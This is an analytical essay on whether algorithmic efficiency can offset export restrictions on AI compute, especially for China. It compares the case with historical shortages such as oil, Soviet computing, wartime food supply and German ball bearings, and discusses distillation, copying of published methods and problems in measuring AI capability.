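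The Lucas critique applies to the finding that efficiency in AI research depends on scale. That finding comes from a period when scale kept growing, so it may not hold under a restriction. Some evidence suggests that researchers can make training small models much more efficient. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2's accuracy fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. But training time can fall because programmers keep chips busier, so the number of operations may have fallen by less. Even a large reduction in operations at GPT-2's level would not show that the same methods could produce a frontier model.

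### Efficient methods spread to rivals

A country that learns to use less oil benefits whether or not its neighbours do the same. But when companies and governments compete to have the most capable AI, a method that saves compute may not change their relative position if they all adopt it.

Suppose one developer has ten units of training compute and another has one, and capability depends on compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. The smaller developer discovers a method that doubles efficiency and publishes it. Once both use it, they have the equivalent of 20 units and two. Each needs half as much compute for a given capability, but the larger developer still has a tenfold advantage. RAND made this point about DeepSeek, whose American competitors could use its published methods on hundreds of thousands of advanced chips.

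Methods also spread in some of the earlier cases. British machines designed for Indian cotton helped foreign spinners, and Lockheed used a published Soviet equation to design stealth aircraft.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether companies with a tenth of their rivals' compute can make up the difference through efficiency. Such a gap is realistic, since Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Smaller developers have a stronger incentive to try risky methods that save compute, and they lose less when an experiment fails than companies running enormous training jobs do. But richer companies can run more experiments and pay more for staff. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek.

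Copying helps smaller developers avoid some research. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, sometimes with several times less compute. But larger companies can copy too, especially when their competitors publish models and methods. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for final training, so copying has not removed the need for research.

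Distillation favours the company that is behind, because its model can learn from a stronger one. Epoch AI estimates that distillation could let smaller developers get close to the leaders with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. The evidence is patchy. For instance, the open model Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as much text, but distillation was only one of several techniques its developers used.

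Epoch AI also thinks that the overall compute gap between American and Chinese companies has stayed roughly constant, and that this explains why the capability gap has too. It calls this a weak guess because few companies publish their total compute. If it is right, greater efficiency has helped Chinese companies keep pace but not catch up.

The size of the gap matters less when a task requires only a fixed level of capability. If a model is good enough to translate documents or find a particular software flaw, its owner can use it for that even if a rival has a much better model. Efficient methods make such models available to more people, including those with few chips. A restriction could therefore preserve a country's lead without keeping a particular capability from its rivals.

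### The price of compute and the advancing frontier

A barrel of oil contained about as much energy in 2019 as in 1973, but a dollar buys much more computing every year. RAND reports that hardware performance for a given price doubles about every two years, and that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Better hardware would explain about a fourfold saving over those four years, and better methods and other changes would explain a further saving of about 50-fold.

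A fixed amount of compute therefore achieves more over time, but falls further behind what unrestricted developers use. Suppose a restricted developer has a tenth of the leader's training compute and can't get any more. If better methods cut the compute needed threefold each year, the restricted developer will match the leader's present capability in about two years. Training compute for notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to research that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If the leader's compute continued to grow 4.5-fold a year, the leader would by then have more than 200 times as much training compute as the restricted developer.

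The restriction on China is less strict than that. DeepSeek used about three times as much training compute for V4-Pro in April 2026 as for V3 in December 2024, whereas growth of 4.5-fold a year would have meant more than a sevenfold increase over that period. These are only two models from one company and may not represent Chinese developers as a whole, but they show how a developer can gain access to more compute and still fall behind.

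Oil shortages are a weak comparison for restrictions on AI compute, because nobody needed ten times as much oil every two years to stay competitive. Soviet computing is a closer match, because Soviet machines improved quickly but remained years behind American ones.

A restricted country may also benefit less from falling compute prices, because the newest chips often provide the most compute for the money. RAND reports that Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI chip from 2022, was only 1.2 times as fast as its predecessor, while the leading manufacturers were tripling performance with each generation. If Chinese factories caught up, the chip controls would matter less, whether or not Chinese AI developers had become more efficient.

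### Measuring capability

GDP has many problems as a measure of output, but economists agree on its unit. If GDP in constant prices doubles, the value of goods and services at those prices has doubled. There is no similar agreement on what it means for one AI model to be twice as capable as another.

The choice of capability scale can reverse the apparent change in input intensity, even when the models and their test results are the same. In Epoch AI's capabilities index, tenfold more training compute goes with about 15 more points. If a model's score rises from 135 to 150, compute per point rises ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues instead define capability as e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the score. On that scale, the same 15 points multiply capability by more than three million, and compute per unit of capability falls by a factor of about 300,000.

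Researchers usually avoid needing a unit of capability by comparing how much compute two methods need to reach the same score. This is the best available measure, but the result depends on the test. Epoch AI examined Qwen models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. This learning saved the equivalent of several times the original training compute on the GPQA science questions, and hundreds of times that compute or more on a mathematics test.

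The result also depends on the method chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models. The models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays the same, with the models needing half as much compute each year. A forecaster could therefore correctly report rapid progress relative to an old method even though nobody had improved on the current one.

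Published estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues list several for language models, ranging from 1.5-fold a year for initial training at small scale to tenfold a year for all stages of training combined. A developer would need almost six years to offset a tenfold shortage of compute at the slower rate, and one year at the faster rate.

A saving in compute may also be limited to a narrow range of tasks. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI may improve faster at work that a computer can check easily, such as mathematics and programming, than at less clearly defined work. Test scores could then rise quickly while the economic value of the models rose slowly. Compute per benchmark score covers only the skills in the benchmark, whereas oil per unit of GDP takes in everything an economy produces.

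### China and the Soviet Union

Soviet computing is the closest precedent in technology, but the Soviet economy was very different from China's. *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, written for the newsletter ChinaTalk, compares the two countries. It is by Oskar Galeev, who studies the history of AI at Johns Hopkins University, and Girish Sastry, a policy researcher who previously worked at OpenAI.

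Soviet computers rarely sold even within the Eastern Bloc, while Chinese technology companies have export markets. A Soviet mathematician who found a faster algorithm had no software company through which to sell it, while a Chinese developer that reduces its computing costs can lower its prices and gain customers worldwide. Under the theory of directed technical change, China should therefore respond more strongly to scarcity than the Soviet Union did. Income from sales also helps Chinese companies rent or buy more chips, which reduces the scarcity.

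China also has more access to foreign expertise than the Soviet Union did. The Soviet Union gained a few American engineers, notably Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant, but could not recruit abroad on a large scale. China has attracted specialists from ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, and from TSMC. But it also loses AI researchers to American institutions, and Epoch AI notes that the vast majority of those who move stay there.

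The Soviet Union made poor use of the foreign computers it did obtain. Galeev and Sastry describe a truck factory, military plants, the state tourism company and the Soviet Olympic Committee all pursuing the same IBM computer. Ministries outbid one another and asked several intelligence agencies for identical machines. Chinese companies and local governments have similarly stockpiled chips inefficiently, but China's central government is trying to coordinate the provinces better.

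China can also retaliate by restricting rare earths and other materials that chip makers need. CoCom already existed when transistors began to transform electronics, whereas the United States now has to persuade allies to limit an established trade with China. South Korea and the Netherlands, for example, have large semiconductor industries and close economic ties to China.

These differences suggest that China will adapt better than the Soviet Union did, but they don't establish how much better. Some of them mainly make the controls easier to evade, which would increase the supply of compute without changing its relationship to capability. China's stronger industry also doesn't remove technical constraints, such as the difficulty of making advanced chips without the best equipment. The Soviet case is an uncertain benchmark even before adjusting for these differences, because Galeev and Sastry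 say that CoCom worked in practice but later call its results mixed even under nearly ideal conditions.

### Which cases people remember

A list of famous shortages may overstate how often people adapt, because a successful adaptation leaves behind inventions, companies and a good story. If 30 out of 100 shortages led to successful adaptation, and historians wrote about 80% of the successes and 20% of the failures, readers would know of 24 successes and 14 failures. They would think adaptation succeeded 63% of the time, when the true figure was 30%.

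There is no complete list of past shortages, so we can't calculate how often they ended in failure. The known cases could overrepresent failures, since famines and military defeats are memorable. But many failures are hard to find, because a company that can't get a material may close or drop a product without leaving any records, and a patent study can't count inventions that nobody made.

The cases in earlier sections share some of this bias. Economists study oil, British cotton and American farms partly because they have good data, which tends to come from rich countries with large industries and working patent systems, where one would also expect substitution and invention to be easiest. Looking at failures within each case offsets this bias a little. For example, lettuce and tomato growers lost workers under the same law, but only tomato growers had a harvester ready.

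### Essential goods and essential uses

The economist Mancur Olson defended the optimistic view of shortages in *The Economics of the Wartime Shortage* (1963). He asked how Britain, which depended heavily on imported food, avoided famine in the Napoleonic War and both world wars. According to a VoxEU column, Olson argued that only some uses of a good are essential, not the good itself. A rich country uses grain for luxuries as well as bread. When grain runs short, it can give up the luxuries, grow more, or eat something else.

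If an extra dollar's worth of food were worth more to a country than an extra dollar's worth of steel, the country would buy more food and less steel until the two were equally valuable. Losing a little food should therefore do about as much harm as losing an equal value of anything else, but this reasoning about marginal changes doesn't apply to losing all food.

Olson had made a similar argument in 1962 about the bombing of German ball-bearing factories. Allied planners thought ball bearings were essential to German weapons production. From August to October 1943, American bombers largely destroyed the factories around Schweinfurt, which had about half of Germany's ball-bearing capacity. German war production hardly changed. Manufacturers had been using ball bearings in many places where plain bearings would do, and Germany quickly moved labour and capital into rebuilding capacity elsewhere.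 Olson criticised models that assumed fixed proportions of inputs, because they made the loss of any component look disastrous.

Britain's experience in the Second World War also supports him. Before the war, the country imported nearly two-thirds of its calories. By 1942, food imports had fallen to half their rate in the war's first nine months, but calorie consumption per person stayed almost constant.

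The First World War shows that a country's dependence on imports can be a poor guide to the damage a blockade does. Broadberry and Vonyó, in *Blockading Britain and Germany during World War 1*, report that Britain produced 35% of its food before the war and Germany 80%, yet Britain fed itself adequately while Germany went short. Harrison's university lecture slides, *World War I* (2019), put bread and flour consumption per person in 1918 at 107% of the pre-war level in Britain and 63% in Germany. He also cites an estimate of 750,000 German deaths from hunger.

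Broadberry and Vonyó attribute at most about a quarter of the fall in German food consumption to the blockade, and most of the rest to a collapse in German farming. Harrison explains that the war effort took men, horses, machinery and nitrates (used in both fertiliser and explosives) away from farms. Germany replaced imported nitrates with nitrogen compounds made at home, but the army needed those too. A country short of many things at once has fewer spare resources with which to replace any one of them.

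Olson acknowledged that substitution works best in a wealthy economy, where every good has many inessential uses, and when the shortage is partial. His example of substitution failing was German oil at the end of the Second World War. Germany had built factories to make oil from coal because it had little oil of its own. In the summer of 1944, repeated bombing cut their output below what the country consumed, and in August Germany also lost access to Romania's oilfields. By December, its plans for the Ardennes offensive depended on capturing Allied fuel.

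A country can survive a shortage, and even adapt to it successfully, without changing how much output it gets from each unit of input. Britons changed where their food came from and what they ate during the war, but they did not learn to live on fewer calories. A government short of AI chips could similarly move chips from less important services to a few priority projects, which might do as well as before while still needing as much compute.

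A single AI developer has less room to do this. It can serve fewer customers, which reduces its income, or run fewer experiments, which slows the search for better methods. Olson's argument therefore applies more readily to a country's total supply of chips than to one company trying to train a frontier model.

China meets Olson's conditions for successful substitution fairly well, because its economy is large and its chip shortage has been partial. Its companies bought H800s legally for a year, rented computing power abroad and apparently obtained some banned chips. Their progress so far shows how they adapt to a leaky restriction. German oil production in 1944 is a reason not to assume that they would adapt as well to a much tighter one.
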